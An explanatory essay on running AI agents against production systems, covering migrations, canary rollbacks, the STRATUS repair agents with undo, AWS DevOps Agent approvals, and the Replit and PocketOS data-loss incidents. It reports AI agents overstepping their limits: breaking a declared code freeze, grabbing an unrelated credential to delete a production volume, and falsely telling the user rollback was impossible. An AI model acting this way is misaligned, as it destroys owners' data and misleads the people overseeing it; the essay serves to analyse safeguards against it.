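6. Restart the delivery texts.

The software and the database both use the old name before step 3 and the new name after step 4. If the agent stops between those steps, the software looks for a column that no longer exists, and customers can't log in until somebody intervenes.

Auto mode could stop the agent at that point. If the owner explicitly asked the agent to rename the column in production but did not mention a deployment, the classifier might allow step 3 and block step 4. Renaming the column back is another production migration, so the classifier might block that too. The agent should therefore get approval for the whole sequence before step 1, including the commands needed to reverse it.

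A better plan would avoid the gap by adding the new column, keeping the two columns in sync, and removing the old one only when no running software uses it. Engineers can limit the damage in several ways if a gap is unavoidable.

A transaction is a group of database changes that take effect together or not at all. If the agent disconnects before committing the transaction, the database discards all of the changes. Suppose the agent is moving a customer's loyalty points from one account to another and stops after subtracting them from the first. The points would be lost unless the agent was using a transaction, in which case both balances would stay as they were.

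Some databases, such as PostgreSQL, can include most schema changes in a transaction, while MySQL commits most of them immediately. Neither can include the deployment in step 4, because that happens outside the database. If the agent stops with its connection still open, the unfinished transaction could keep other users from changing the same rows. A time limit on idle transactions prevents this.

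A lock stops two agents or engineers from making the same change at once. If an agent halts while holding an ordinary lock, nobody else can make the change until someone removes the lock. A lock with expiry, often called a lease, might last ten minutes unless the agent renews it. After that, another worker can take over.

But the original agent may only have been slow, and could resume work after its lease expires. To guard against this, the lock service can give each new lease a higher number, and the database can reject any write with a lower number than the highest it has received. Only the right to work on the change should expire. If the pause on delivery texts also expired after ten minutes, the texting program would restart and look for a column that was gone.

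To make a task resumable, the agent can record each completed step in storage that survives if the agent stops, much like the stable storage in Schneider's design. Each step should also be safe to repeat, since the agent might stop after completing a step but before recording it. For example, setting a phone number to "+33 1 55 50 14 70" twice does no harm, but adding "+33" to the front twice creates an invalid number.

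According to Anthropic, if the connection fails after the agent has completed a command request, Claude Code keeps the completed part and continues from there. It does not send the whole request to the model again, because that could run the same command twice.

For a large change, the agent can combine transactions with a progress record. To update 4 million customers, it could work in 4,000 batches of 1,000 and record each batch's number in the same transaction as its changes. If it stopped during batch 2,318, the database would discard that batch's changes, and the next worker could restart there without touching the first 2,317 batches. In the column example, if the record showed that step 3 had finished but step 4 had not, the engineer on call would know why customers could not log in and that deploying the new software should fix it.

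## Automatic rollback and on-call paging in STRATUS

An engineer can use a progress record to finish a half-done change, but only after being alerted to the problem. For new releases, teams often automate both the alert and the response, using software that monitors the new version and rolls it back if errors rise. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extended automatic rollback to repairs. In this research system, AI agents diagnose a failing cloud service, change it, and undo the changes that did not help.

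### A canary release in numbers

Suppose the shop gets 10,000 requests a minute and makes a canary release, which sends 5% of requests to the new version (the canary) and the rest to the old one (the control). Normally 0.1% of requests fail, but a fault in the new version makes 1% of its requests fail. A program rolls back the release if the canary returns 10 errors within five minutes.

| | Requests in five minutes | Expected errors if sound (0.1%) | Expected errors if faulty (1%) |
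|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 2,500 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Release to everyone | 50,000 | 50 | 500 |

The faulty canary would return its tenth error after about two minutes. If rollback immediately followed, about 10 requests would have failed, whereas a full release would cause 500 errors in five minutes.

The threshold of 10 works well here because it is far from both expected error counts, 2.5 and 25. If errors occur independently, a sound canary has about a 1 in 3,600 chance of reaching 10 errors in five minutes, and a faulty one has about a 1 in 4,500 chance of staying below 10. A milder fault, such as a new version that fails 0.3% of the time, is harder to catch. The expected count is then 7.5, and the program would roll the version back in only about 22% of five-minute periods. Over half an hour, the expected counts would be 15 for a sound version and 45 for this one, which are easier to tell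 apart, but the fault would affect more customers.

A fixed error count also stops working when traffic changes. At night, with 1,000 requests a minute, the faulty canary would return only 2.5 errors in five minutes, as many as a sound one returns by day. If the shop's payment provider has an outage, errors may rise in both versions and cause the program to roll back a sound release. Comparing the canary's error rate with the control's over the same period reduces both problems. O'Reilly's *Canarying Releases* describes this method as effectively an A/B test.

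Teams usually compare several measurements. *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide from the makers of the open-source deployment tool Spinnaker, recommends comparing response time, errors and saturation (how close the servers are to full). Spinnaker combines the comparisons into a score, and the guide suggests starting with a pass mark of 95 and adjusting it for each application.

Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Davidovich and Chamley in *Canary analysis*, though a team with different software may get a different result. At CloudKitchens, more than 80% of service releases go through a canary. Dauginis and Chen argue in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that companies will need such checks more as AI writes more of their code, because careful human inspection may not keep up.

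### What error counts miss

A rollback does not repair data the canary has already written to the database. Suppose the canary's 2,500 requests include 200 logins, 20 of them by customers with foreign phone numbers. If the canary contains the shop's phone-number bug, those 20 customers' numbers will still lack their country codes after the rollback.

The bug might not even trigger a rollback. It causes no errors, delays or extra load, so the canary would pass on all three of Spinnaker's recommended measurements, and the team would release the new version to everyone.

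To catch this kind of damage, the team needs to measure the data itself. For example, it could compare the share of saved phone numbers with a country code in the canary and the control. It could also record which software version last changed each customer's record, which would make the 20 damaged numbers easy to find. But somebody has to think of such a check in advance.

### How STRATUS divides the work

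STRATUS repairs services that run on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Engineers give Kubernetes a description of what should be running, such as three copies of a checkout program, and it keeps adjusting the cluster to match. This makes many changes easy to reverse, because Kubernetes returns the cluster to its earlier arrangement when given the earlier description.

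The system has four agents:

- The **detection agent** looks for signs of failure in logs and other monitoring data.
- The **diagnosis agent** works out which component is failing and why.
- The **mitigation agent** plans a repair and runs the commands.
- The **undo agent** reverses a repair that did not work.

An ordinary program decides which agent runs next. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read, and the mitigation and undo agents can never make changes at the same time.

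Whenever the mitigation agent changes something, STRATUS saves the command and the changed object's earlier state on a stack. The undo agent then reverses the changes from newest to oldest. The order matters if the mitigation agent has changed the same setting twice, say from A to B and then from B to C. Undoing the newer change restores B, and then undoing the older one restores A. In the opposite order, the setting would end at B.

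When the mitigation agent reports that a repair has worked, STRATUS checks whether the original alert has cleared, whether test requests succeed, and whether the cluster's components are healthy. In one test, a service was running the wrong program file. Every component looked healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed, so STRATUS kept working until it found the wrong file.

### The no-regression rule

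Chen and colleagues wanted to guarantee that a repair could not leave the service worse than before. They measure how bad things are with a severity score:

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service commitments + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The positive weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ set how much each problem counts. A complete outage has infinite severity. A service commitment might be to answer 99% of requests within a second.

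Each repair is a transaction of at most 20 commands. STRATUS records the state at the start, runs the commands and measures severity again. If severity is higher, the undo agent restores the recorded state; otherwise, STRATUS keeps the changes.

In one of the paper's illustrations, the agent stops a program, corrects it and restarts three copies. Severity rises from 15 to 22, then falls to 11, and STRATUS keeps the repair because 11 is below 15. In another, the agent installs a faulty version, and severity rises from 15 to 24, then to 30. STRATUS undoes the repair, which returns severity to 15.

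If severity starts at 15, it never exceeds 15 between repairs, however many the agent tries. This is because reading logs does not change the system, a kept repair cannot raise severity, and an undone repair restores the state that preceded it. Chen and colleagues call this guarantee transactional no-regression.

This guarantee is narrower than it may sound, because severity can still rise during a repair, as it did in both illustrations. Chen and colleagues describe the intermediate states as hidden from the other agents, but customers could still notice them.

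The proof also assumes that only STRATUS changes the system. In a real service, a second machine can fail during the diagnosis, or an engineer might be making changes too. So the rule limits only the harm that STRATUS adds, and only as far as the severity score measures it. The score would fall, for example, if a repair cleared five alerts but deleted a thousand customer records without triggering a new alert.

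### One failed repair and its reversal

For one test, the researchers broke a demonstration hotel-booking service by redeploying it without its storage classes, which tell Kubernetes how to provide disk space. Without them, the service's databases could not start.

The diagnosis agent found errors in two parts of the service. The mitigation agent read the logs, wrongly blamed a network connection, and submitted its solution without changing anything. All 117 test requests failed, so STRATUS rejected the submission.

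The mitigation agent then noticed that a database was waiting for a storage class called `geo-storage`, which did not exist. A trial run caught an error in the agent's first command. The next command created `geo-storage` but configured it to request disks from AWS, which this cluster could not use, so the database kept waiting. When this attempt ended, the checks found 12 problems in the cluster.

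The undo agent took the one entry off the stack and deleted the new storage class. Kubernetes does not let anyone change the disk provider of an existing storage class, so the correct command would have failed on the next attempt if the faulty class had remained.

On that attempt, the mitigation agent had a summary of what had gone wrong. It unnecessarily restarted the network program it had blamed earlier. Then it listed the cluster's existing storage classes, saw which disk provider they used, and created all six missing classes with that provider. After a five-minute wait, every test request succeeded. In the published results, this problem took 14 minutes and cost $6.70 in model fees, more than the other 12 problems in the same benchmark combined.

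The faulty storage class had not obviously made the service worse, so the formal rule probably did not require removing it. STRATUS removed it because the repair had failed. In practice, STRATUS undoes useless repairs as well as harmful ones, and this stricter behavior seems to have made the second attempt possible.

### Success rates with and without undo

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on repair problems from two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, which run small cloud services and deliberately break them. These are the results with OpenAI's GPT-4o:

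| | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, retrying without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, one attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| The benchmark's own agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |

Two other agents, Flash and ReAct, solved 38.5% and 23.1% of the AIOpsLab problems. STRATUS solved only 23.1% of the problems with the weaker models GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, but AIOpsLab's own agent solved fewer with the same models.

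On AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved two problems on the first attempt, three when it could retry from where the last attempt ended, and nine when it used undo to return to the starting state before each retry. Without undo, it did worse than the benchmark's own agent. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs leave a system harder to fix, as the faulty storage class would have done.

On ITBench, STRATUS solved nine of the 18 problems (50%) both with and without undo. In eight of the 18, restarting the affected program removed the fault, because the software that injected the fault did not recognize the restarted copy. Restarts could therefore account for eight of the nine solved problems. A restart would not fix a wrong setting or a broken disk in a real service, so STRATUS would probably do worse there.

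The evidence for undo therefore comes from 13 problems, and six of them account for the whole difference. The 69.2% success rate, measured at temperature zero, is also the best of five results. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and at the four higher settings Chen and colleagues tested, success was between 33% and 56%. They had a reason to prefer zero, since engineers want predictable repairs, but the spread suggests the exact figure is fragile.

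Retrying also takes time. STRATUS averaged nearly 14 minutes per AIOpsLab problem, compared with under 4 minutes for the benchmark's own agent. It retried at least once on more than 80% of the problems, and at least five times on more than 30%. Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, would probably solve more problems at the first attempt and so might need undo less often. They would still need it when an attempt failed.

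### Which actions STRATUS assumes it can reverse

The guarantee depends on an assumption that Chen and colleagues call faithful undo, which means that undoing a repair restores the earlier state exactly. To make this more realistic, they allow only actions that have a matching undo:

- Changes to Kubernetes descriptions are allowed, because STRATUS can restore the earlier description.
- When the agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves it to a backup volume instead.
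- STRATUS blocks the deletion of a namespace, the named group that holds an application's components.
- It also blocks interactive sessions and commands chained together, which are harder to check. About 10% of the commands that agents running GPT-4o issued would otherwise have left them hanging.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive commands and that perfect undo is impractical for an application's data and its interactions with other systems. For example, STRATUS could not restore the shop's lost country codes or recall an email.

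Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) object in *POLAR* that people can inspect a rollback in STRATUS only after the actions have run. Their system looks for a way to reverse each action *before* it runs. A person first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed, and the system then scores each action from 0 to 1. The score is near 1 for an exact reversal, lower for a reversal with a loss, such as a cancellation fee, and 0 for an effect on an outside party. A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring action, and the system refuses anything below 0.80.

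In simulated customer service, the check improved average task scores in only eight of 18 combinations of model and task type, including four of six models on airline tasks. Stronger models often did worse with it. The scores measure task completion, not how much harm the check prevented. Still, an agent that repairs live services does few enough things that somebody could plausibly write the list.

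A design in *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) goes further by limiting the repair agent to seven kinds of action. A small separate program checks every plan before it runs. If it rejects a plan, it returns the reason, and the agent can try again up to three times. The design's safety does not depend on the model's judgement, but a fault that needs any other kind of action has to wait for a person.

### When to page a person

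Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) reserves pages for problems that are urgent, that already affect users or soon will, and that need a person to think. If the right response is always the same, a program should carry it out. Applied to the shop, that might work as follows:

- **The canary returns 10 errors at 3 a.m. and the rollback works.** Nobody needs to wake up. The engineers can look for the bug in the morning.
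- **The rollback finishes but the errors continue.** The system should page someone, because customers are still affected and the automatic response has failed.
- **A disk will be full in ten days.** This needs attention but not tonight, so it belongs in the team's list of tasks.
- **Country codes are disappearing from saved phone numbers.** No customer has seen an error, but the damage grows with every login, and somebody has to decide whether to stop logins. This deserves a page.

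The engineer who receives a page acknowledges it to confirm that someone is handling the problem. If nobody acknowledges it in time, the system escalates, usually by paging a second engineer. According to Google's book, typical response times are 5 minutes for services that users depend on directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. The emails that Knight's staff left unread had no acknowledgement or escalation process.

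A repair agent should probably not be able to acknowledge pages. Acknowledging a page stops the escalation even if the fault remains, so an agent stuck on a repair it cannot complete could silence the alarm while customers wait.

The team also has to decide how long an agent may try before a person is notified. STRATUS can notify people when it finishes or needs help, and it can retry up to nine times. On the four AIOpsLab problems it failed to solve, it ran for between 22 and 35 minutes. A team that waited for it to give up would have left customers without the service for that long before an engineer was called. If customers are already affected, it is better to page someone at once, or after a few minutes, and let the agent work while the engineer is on the way. The undo stack can then also show the engineer what the agent has changed.

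Paging too readily can overload on-call engineers. Google's book estimates that a real incident takes about six hours on average, including follow-up, and recommends at most two per 12-hour shift. False alarms take less time, but frequent ones make people less attentive, as frequent approval requests do.

The canary's threshold affects how many false pages engineers receive. Suppose the shop makes 20 releases a day and pages an engineer at every rollback. With a threshold of 10 errors in five minutes, sound releases would cause about two false pages a year. Lowering the threshold to 5 would catch milder faults, but about 11% of sound canaries would reach it, causing about two false pages a day. The shop could use the lower threshold for automatic rollbacks, which cause little disruption, and page someone only if errors stay high afterwards.

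### What AWS DevOps Agent may do alone

AWS advertises its DevOps Agent as an "autonomous on-call engineer", but its autonomy mostly covers investigation. According to AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*, the agent starts work when an alert or support ticket arrives, examines logs, measurements and recent code changes, and proposes a repair plan with steps for checking that the repair worked and for reverting it. InfoQ (2026) reported in April that the general release could also investigate applications on Microsoft Azure and on customers' own servers.

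Until August 2026 the agent could not make changes. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested the new ability and described its limits using AWS's documentation. A change has to pass four checks:

1. The customer's role for the agent must permit the action. AWS's ready-made role permits almost everything except managing accounts, identities and credentials.
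2. The action must be on AWS's list of supported actions.
3. A person must approve it. The agent then gets temporary credentials that cover only the approved action and the resources it affects.
4. The action must not be one that AWS always refuses. The agent will not delete resources such as databases or servers, for example, even if the role permits it and a person approves.

The fourth check would stop an agent from repeating what Kiro reportedly did to Cost Explorer, even if the agent had a broad role and someone carelessly approved its action.

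STRATUS and AWS DevOps Agent therefore protect a service in different ways:

| | AWS DevOps Agent | STRATUS |
|---|---|---|
| Does alone | Investigates and proposes a repair | Investigates, repairs, checks the result and undoes failed repairs |
| Needs approval for | Every change | Nothing, within its permitted actions |
| Always refuses | Deleting resources, and some changes to permissions | Deleting a namespace, and other actions its rules identify as irreversible |
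| If nobody answers | The change waits | It carries on, for up to nine retries |

AWS's *ApprovalAction* describes how the agent pauses to ask for approval and resumes when it receives a decision. An unanswered request should therefore leave the service unchanged, which avoids harm from a wrong repair but prolongs the outage if the repair would have worked. An agent that finds the cause at 2:05 a.m. saves little time if the engineer first sees the request at 7:00. AWS can send the agent's findings to PagerDuty, a paging service, and a team could use PagerDuty's escalation to make sure somebody sees the request. Reverting a repair is also a change and presumably needs another approval, so the engineer should stay available until the repair has passed its checks.

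There is little independent evidence of how well the agent works. Takayama tested it on two demonstration faults. In the first, a missing firewall rule cut off a database. The agent proposed restoring the rule but could not do so, because that action was not on AWS's list. In the second, a missing network route cut off an application. The agent asked for approval, added the route, and the application recovered.

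Classmethod's *I tried to see how far AWS DevOps Agent can identify CDK* describes an earlier trial, from December 2025, that left the tester less satisfied. The application's cloud permissions were defined in code. The agent suggested granting the missing permission with a direct command, which might have restored the service. But the code would still have lacked the permission, so a later deployment could have brought the fault back.

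These trials don't give a success rate, and the evidence on similar systems is not much better. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, found that the evidence for safeguards such as reversible agent actions comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. A team considering such an agent can collect some evidence itself by recreating 20 or 30 past incidents in staging, including a few in which the obvious repair made things worse, and comparing the agent's plans with the repairs that worked.

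## Restoring deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS

STRATUS blocks some deletions because its undo agent could not reverse them. Once an agent has deleted a database, recovery depends on a copy made before the deletion. In July 2025, an AI agent deleted production data belonging to SaaStr, a customer of the app-building platform Replit. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted production data belonging to PocketOS, a small software company. Both companies recovered their data, but each first had reason to think it was permanently lost.

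### A code freeze that was only an instruction

Replit lets people build and host software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent about nine days building an app with it. He told the agent to observe a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the system, and according to SaaStr, he gave it eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent later wrote that it had violated a directive in the project file `replit.md`, 80 Level reported.

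The warnings did not remove the agent's ability to write to the production database, and it deleted records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. By its own explanation, it saw that the database appeared empty, "panicked", and ran a command that makes a database's tables match the definitions in the code. That explanation is incomplete, because if the database was already empty, something else had emptied it. However, Fortune reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the agent had deleted production data.

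The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to his post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quoted, already listed database changes among the things a rollback would revert. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it may have had no basis for its answer. Someone who gets an answer like this should check with the provider before doing anything that might overwrite a surviving copy.

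Lemkin tried another freeze on July 20, and the agent broke it within seconds. He concluded that Replit offered no way to enforce one. Enforcing one would have required removing the agent's write access until the freeze ended. Replit promised a planning-only mode, in which users could talk to the agent without letting it change anything, but SaaStr doubted that this would be a true freeze.

### Separate databases and cheap snapshots

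When the deletion happened, Replit apps used one database for both development and live data. Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that sharing a database made changes simple but deployments risky. It also meant that undoing a mistake could erase valid live data. If an agent damaged a table at noon and the last saved version was from 10:00 a.m., restoring that version would repair the table but erase everything customers had entered in those two hours.

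Soon after the incident, Replit began giving apps separate development and production databases. Replit says the agent can now change only the development database. It can read production data through a read replica, a read-only copy that receives updates from the original.

Changes to the structure of the development database still reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit uses an ordinary program, not the model, to generate the migration that applies these changes. It warns the user about changes that could remove data, offers a test on a migrated copy of production, and waits for approval. If the agent deletes a column in development and the user approves the migration without reading the warning, the user could still lose the live data in that column.

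Replit also keeps earlier versions of the files and the database. *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine*, by Brewster and Chávez, describes a system that combines instant copies of the file system, versioned databases and isolated sandboxes for the agent.

Instant copies usually use a method called copy-on-write. The storage system divides a disk into blocks, and a snapshot is a list of the blocks in use at one moment. When a program changes a block, the system writes the new version somewhere else and keeps the old one. If a database fills 10,000 blocks and an agent changes 30 of them, keeping both versions takes 10,030 blocks instead of 20,000. To restore the snapshot, the system returns to the old list. Unlike STRATUS, it doesn't need a way to reverse each command.

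A user still has to restore the right parts. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback returns the project's files and the agent's conversation to an earlier point but leaves the database unchanged by default. The user can include the development database, but the production database needs a separate restore. After a default rollback, the database may still contain a bad change that the agent's conversation no longer mentions. A similar mismatch made agents do worse in Pakhomov and colleagues' experiment.

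Replit's restriction applies to the production databases it manages. The agent may still be able to change another live database if a developer has stored its address and password in the project. Replit's older system had a related problem: copying an app also copied its database connection, so two apps could write to the same data. Replit shut down those shared databases in June 2026.

### How one request deleted PocketOS's data

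PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The account that its founder, Jer Crane, posted on April 25, 2026, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened the day before:

1. An agent was doing a routine task in staging. It ran in Cursor, a coding tool, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.
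2. The agent ran into a credential mismatch. It chose to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a disk that the hosting provider, Railway, attaches to a service.
3. To do that, it looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway one `volumeDelete` request. The volume it named held the production database.

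The deletion took nine seconds. Railway asked for no confirmation, and the volume's backups disappeared too.

The credential mismatch was a good point for the agent to stop and ask a person. Instead, it found a more powerful credential. PocketOS could have prevented this by keeping production tokens off any machine where an agent works, or by using tokens that expire quickly.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. Many news reports repeated this "confession", but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to a leading question. The rule it quoted was about destructive Git commands, not deleting disks. Crane concluded, more usefully, that instructions in a prompt are only advice, so the provider has to enforce limits in its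 own interface and tokens.

### Where Crane and Railway disagreed

Railway confirmed the main facts in a post by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The request had a valid token, and Railway executed it immediately. Crane and Railway gave different accounts of the tokens and the backups.

Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over the account. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists four types of access:

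- **Account token.** It reaches everything in the account, across all of the user's workspaces.
- **Workspace token.** It reaches one workspace, which suits a team's automated deployments.
- **Project token.** It reaches one project, and the user can limit it to one environment, such as staging.
- **OAuth.** An outside application gets only the permissions that the user grants it.

PocketOS had an account token. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token page did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

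Crane was therefore wrong that narrower tokens did not exist, but part of his complaint stands. The first three types limit where a token works, but nothing in Abdelwahab's description suggests that they limit what it can do there. Crane wanted to manage domains, presumably for the production service, and needed a token that could do nothing else. A token limited to production would have let him manage them, but it could probably also have deleted the production volume.

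Crane wrote that Railway stored backups in the same volume as the data, so deleting the volume deleted both. Abdelwahab wrote that the request triggered a cascading delete, which removes a record and the records that depend on it, and that this made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. He added that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site for all customers, including those who set up none of their own. He did not say which copy Railway used to restore PocketOS.

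### From apparent loss to recovery

PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were still paying PocketOS through Stripe, a payment company, although their accounts were missing from the restored database.

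More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether the data was recoverable. Railway recovered it on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both sides confirmed the recovery, and that it took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in touch with Crane. Most of the delay apparently came before that contact, although Crane had publicly tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion. PocketOS might have avoided most of the delay if Railway's support process had quickly reached someone with access to the right backups.

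Some early reports are now out of date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that the data had been recovered, "apparently in full". The 30 hours is the time between the deletion and Crane's post, and PocketOS was already running on the old backup by then. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, it used that backup until the data was recovered about two days after the deletion.

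The known harm was therefore a weekend of disruption and a lot of manual work. Some of that work may have continued after the recovery, since PocketOS presumably had to merge the recovered data with bookings its customers entered over the weekend.

### What Railway's 48-hour delay covers

Before the PocketOS incident, Railway used soft delete only in its dashboard, where a deleted volume stayed recoverable for 48 hours. Deletion requests sent through the API, which scripts and agents tend to use, skipped this delay. After the incident, Railway applied the same 48 hours to API requests and began delaying the deletion of backups. If these changes had been in place earlier, Crane could probably have undone the deletion himself that afternoon.

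Soft delete works only if somebody notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a volume at 5:00 p.m. on Friday, the 48-hour recovery window ends at 5:00 p.m. on Sunday, and a company that closes for the weekend would find out on Monday morning, too late to undo it. Railway emails a restoration link after a dashboard deletion, which helps if the email reaches someone who is working. Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days, but the customer has to ask Replit's support staff to recover it.

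Soft delete also protects only the data. The application will probably fail as soon as its database disappears, so customers may still face an outage until somebody restores the volume.

Abdelwahab's post also promotes Guardrails, a feature that lets administrators disable certain actions for other team members. Its two restrictions at the time covered public web domains and network connections, so neither would have stopped an agent from deleting a volume.

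### Two customers with different results

On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer made the same kind of request. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a database that failed to start because two volumes were attached at the same location. The customer tried to fix this by deleting one of them with `volumeDelete`, but chose the one with the production data. The post does not mention an AI agent, so this was apparently a person's mistake.

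The customer asked whether Railway had any snapshot or backup. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The thread doesn't show a recovery. Yet Railway later recovered PocketOS's data after the same request, and Abdelwahab wrote that Railway keeps disaster backups for everyone. A copy of this customer's data may have existed too, and the employee may have been describing only what the product guaranteed. A team shouldn't rely on a recovery method that its provider hasn't promised.

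In May a third customer lost data in a different way. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad reported losing the bookings, customer details and financial records of a children's science education business. In PostgreSQL, "schema" can also mean a named group of tables, and `DROP SCHEMA` with the `CASCADE` option deletes the group and everything in it. The database program kept running normally without those tables.

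The customer had read about PocketOS and asked Railway to check its disaster backups. Someone on Railway's forum answered that the cases were different. PocketOS's agent had deleted a volume, which is part of the infrastructure Railway manages. The `DROP SCHEMA` command was a valid instruction to a database that was working as expected, and Railway could not reverse it unless the customer had made backups.

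This answer reflects the limits of Railway's service more than technical limits. A copy of the whole disk from the previous night would still have contained the tables. The customer accepted the answer and began trying to recover the data from the database's internal log. They also suggested that Railway could ship its databases with a rule that blocks such commands or with automatic backups to outside storage.

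The cases involve two layers. A volume is part of the infrastructure, while tables and rows exist inside the database, and a method that protects one may do nothing for the other:

| Recovery method | Agent deletes the volume | Agent deletes tables in a working database |
|---|---|---|
| Soft delete of the volume | Recoverable until the window closes | No help, since nobody deleted the volume |
| Backup that the provider deletes with the volume | No help | Recoverable up to the last backup |
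| Off-site backup | Recoverable up to the last backup | Recoverable up to the last backup, if the provider will restore it |
| Point-in-time recovery | Recoverable if the backup and log are stored elsewhere | Recoverable to just before the deletion |

### Snapshots and off-site backups

A copy-on-write snapshot shares most of its blocks with the live disk. It is quick to make and useful when an agent damages some of the data, but it can be lost if the disk fails or is erased. An off-site backup is a full copy stored elsewhere, and it takes longer to make and restore.

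Keeping a backup in another country does not protect it from an agent if one token can delete both the backup and the database. The agent can destroy both in the time it took to delete PocketOS's volume. Deleting the backup should require a credential that the agent cannot reach.

Recovery also depends on how long backups are kept. According to Railway's *Backups*, customers can schedule daily backups that Railway keeps for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. If the shop discovered its phone-number bug ten days after the release, every daily backup Railway still had would contain shortened numbers, so the shop would need a weekly or monthly backup from before the release.

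A restore on Railway can be undone, because Railway puts the backup on a new volume, lets the customer review the change, and keeps the old volume in the project. But Railway can restore a backup only to the same project and environment, so a team cannot practice by restoring production data directly into staging. Railway also warns that wiping a volume still deletes all its backups. For data that a business depends on, it is worth keeping another copy outside Railway and occasionally checking that it can be restored.

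### One restore, step by step

Suppose the shop makes an off-site backup every night at 2:00 a.m. and takes about 60 orders an hour. At 3:00 p.m. an agent deletes the orders table.

With only the nightly backup, the shop can restore its database to its state at 2:00 a.m. It loses 13 hours of orders, or about 780, and any changes made to older orders during those hours, such as corrected addresses.

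A continuous log can save almost all of them. PostgreSQL writes each change to a log before applying it to the tables. If the shop copies that log to separate storage throughout the day, it can use point-in-time recovery. DBOS's *Database Application Disaster Recovery Made Easy* explains that this method starts a new database from a backup and then rolls it forward using the log. For the shop, that means loading the 2:00 a.m. backup, replaying the changes in order and stopping just before 3:00 p.m., because replaying the whole log would repeat the deletion.

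| What the shop has | Latest state it can restore | Orders lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly backup only | 2:00 a.m. | About 780 |
| Backup and log, with the log copied elsewhere every five minutes, if the agent deletes the whole server | Between 2:55 and 3:00 p.m. | Up to 5 |
| Backup and complete log, if the agent deletes only the table | Just before the deletion | None |

The shop should avoid replacing the whole live database with the restored one. If nobody notices the deletion until 3:20, customers may have changed their addresses or opened accounts in the meantime, and replacing the database would erase those changes from tables that still work. Engineers can instead restore to a separate database and copy only the orders table back. They then need to check that the restored orders match the other tables, for example by looking for orders from accounts that customers closed after 3:00.

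Recovery also takes time. If the backup is 200 GB and loads at 200 MB a second, loading takes about 17 minutes. If the database replays the log at ten times the speed it was written, 13 hours of changes take another 78 minutes. The shop would be without its orders table for more than an hour and a half, plus however long it took someone to notice the loss. Backing up every six hours would cut the replay to at most 36 minutes.

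## Why rolling back code does not roll back data

SaaStr and PocketOS lost data because an agent deleted it by mistake. A release can cause a similar problem even when it goes as planned, because it may convert data to a form that the previous version of the program cannot use.

Suppose a ticket agency has 1,000,000 customers and stores each name in two columns, `first_name` and `last_name`. A new release replaces them with one column, `full_name`. Its migration joins the two names with a space, saves the result and drops the old columns, and the new sign-up form has a single box for the name. Over the next three hours, 6,000 new customers register. Then the seat map starts crashing for some customers. The fault is unrelated to names, but the same release introduced it, so the engineers want to restore the previous version.

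### What each remedy does

Redeploying the old code is the quickest remedy, but the old code queries the `first_name` column, which no longer exists, so the database returns an error. Hodgson (2023) describes the same failure. Some customers could not choose a seat before the rollback, and now nobody can log in. A program that automatically rolls back a release when errors rise would cause this outage without a human decision.

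The engineers could also write a reverse migration, which changes the database back to its earlier form. They would create the two old columns again and fill them by splitting `full_name`. This works for most names, but any rule for where to split will get some of them wrong:

| What the customer entered | Split at the first space | Split at the last space |
|---|---|---|
| Ada / Lovelace | Correct | Correct |
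| Mary Ann / Evans | Mary / Ann Evans | Correct |
| Ludwig / van Beethoven | Correct | Ludwig van / Beethoven |
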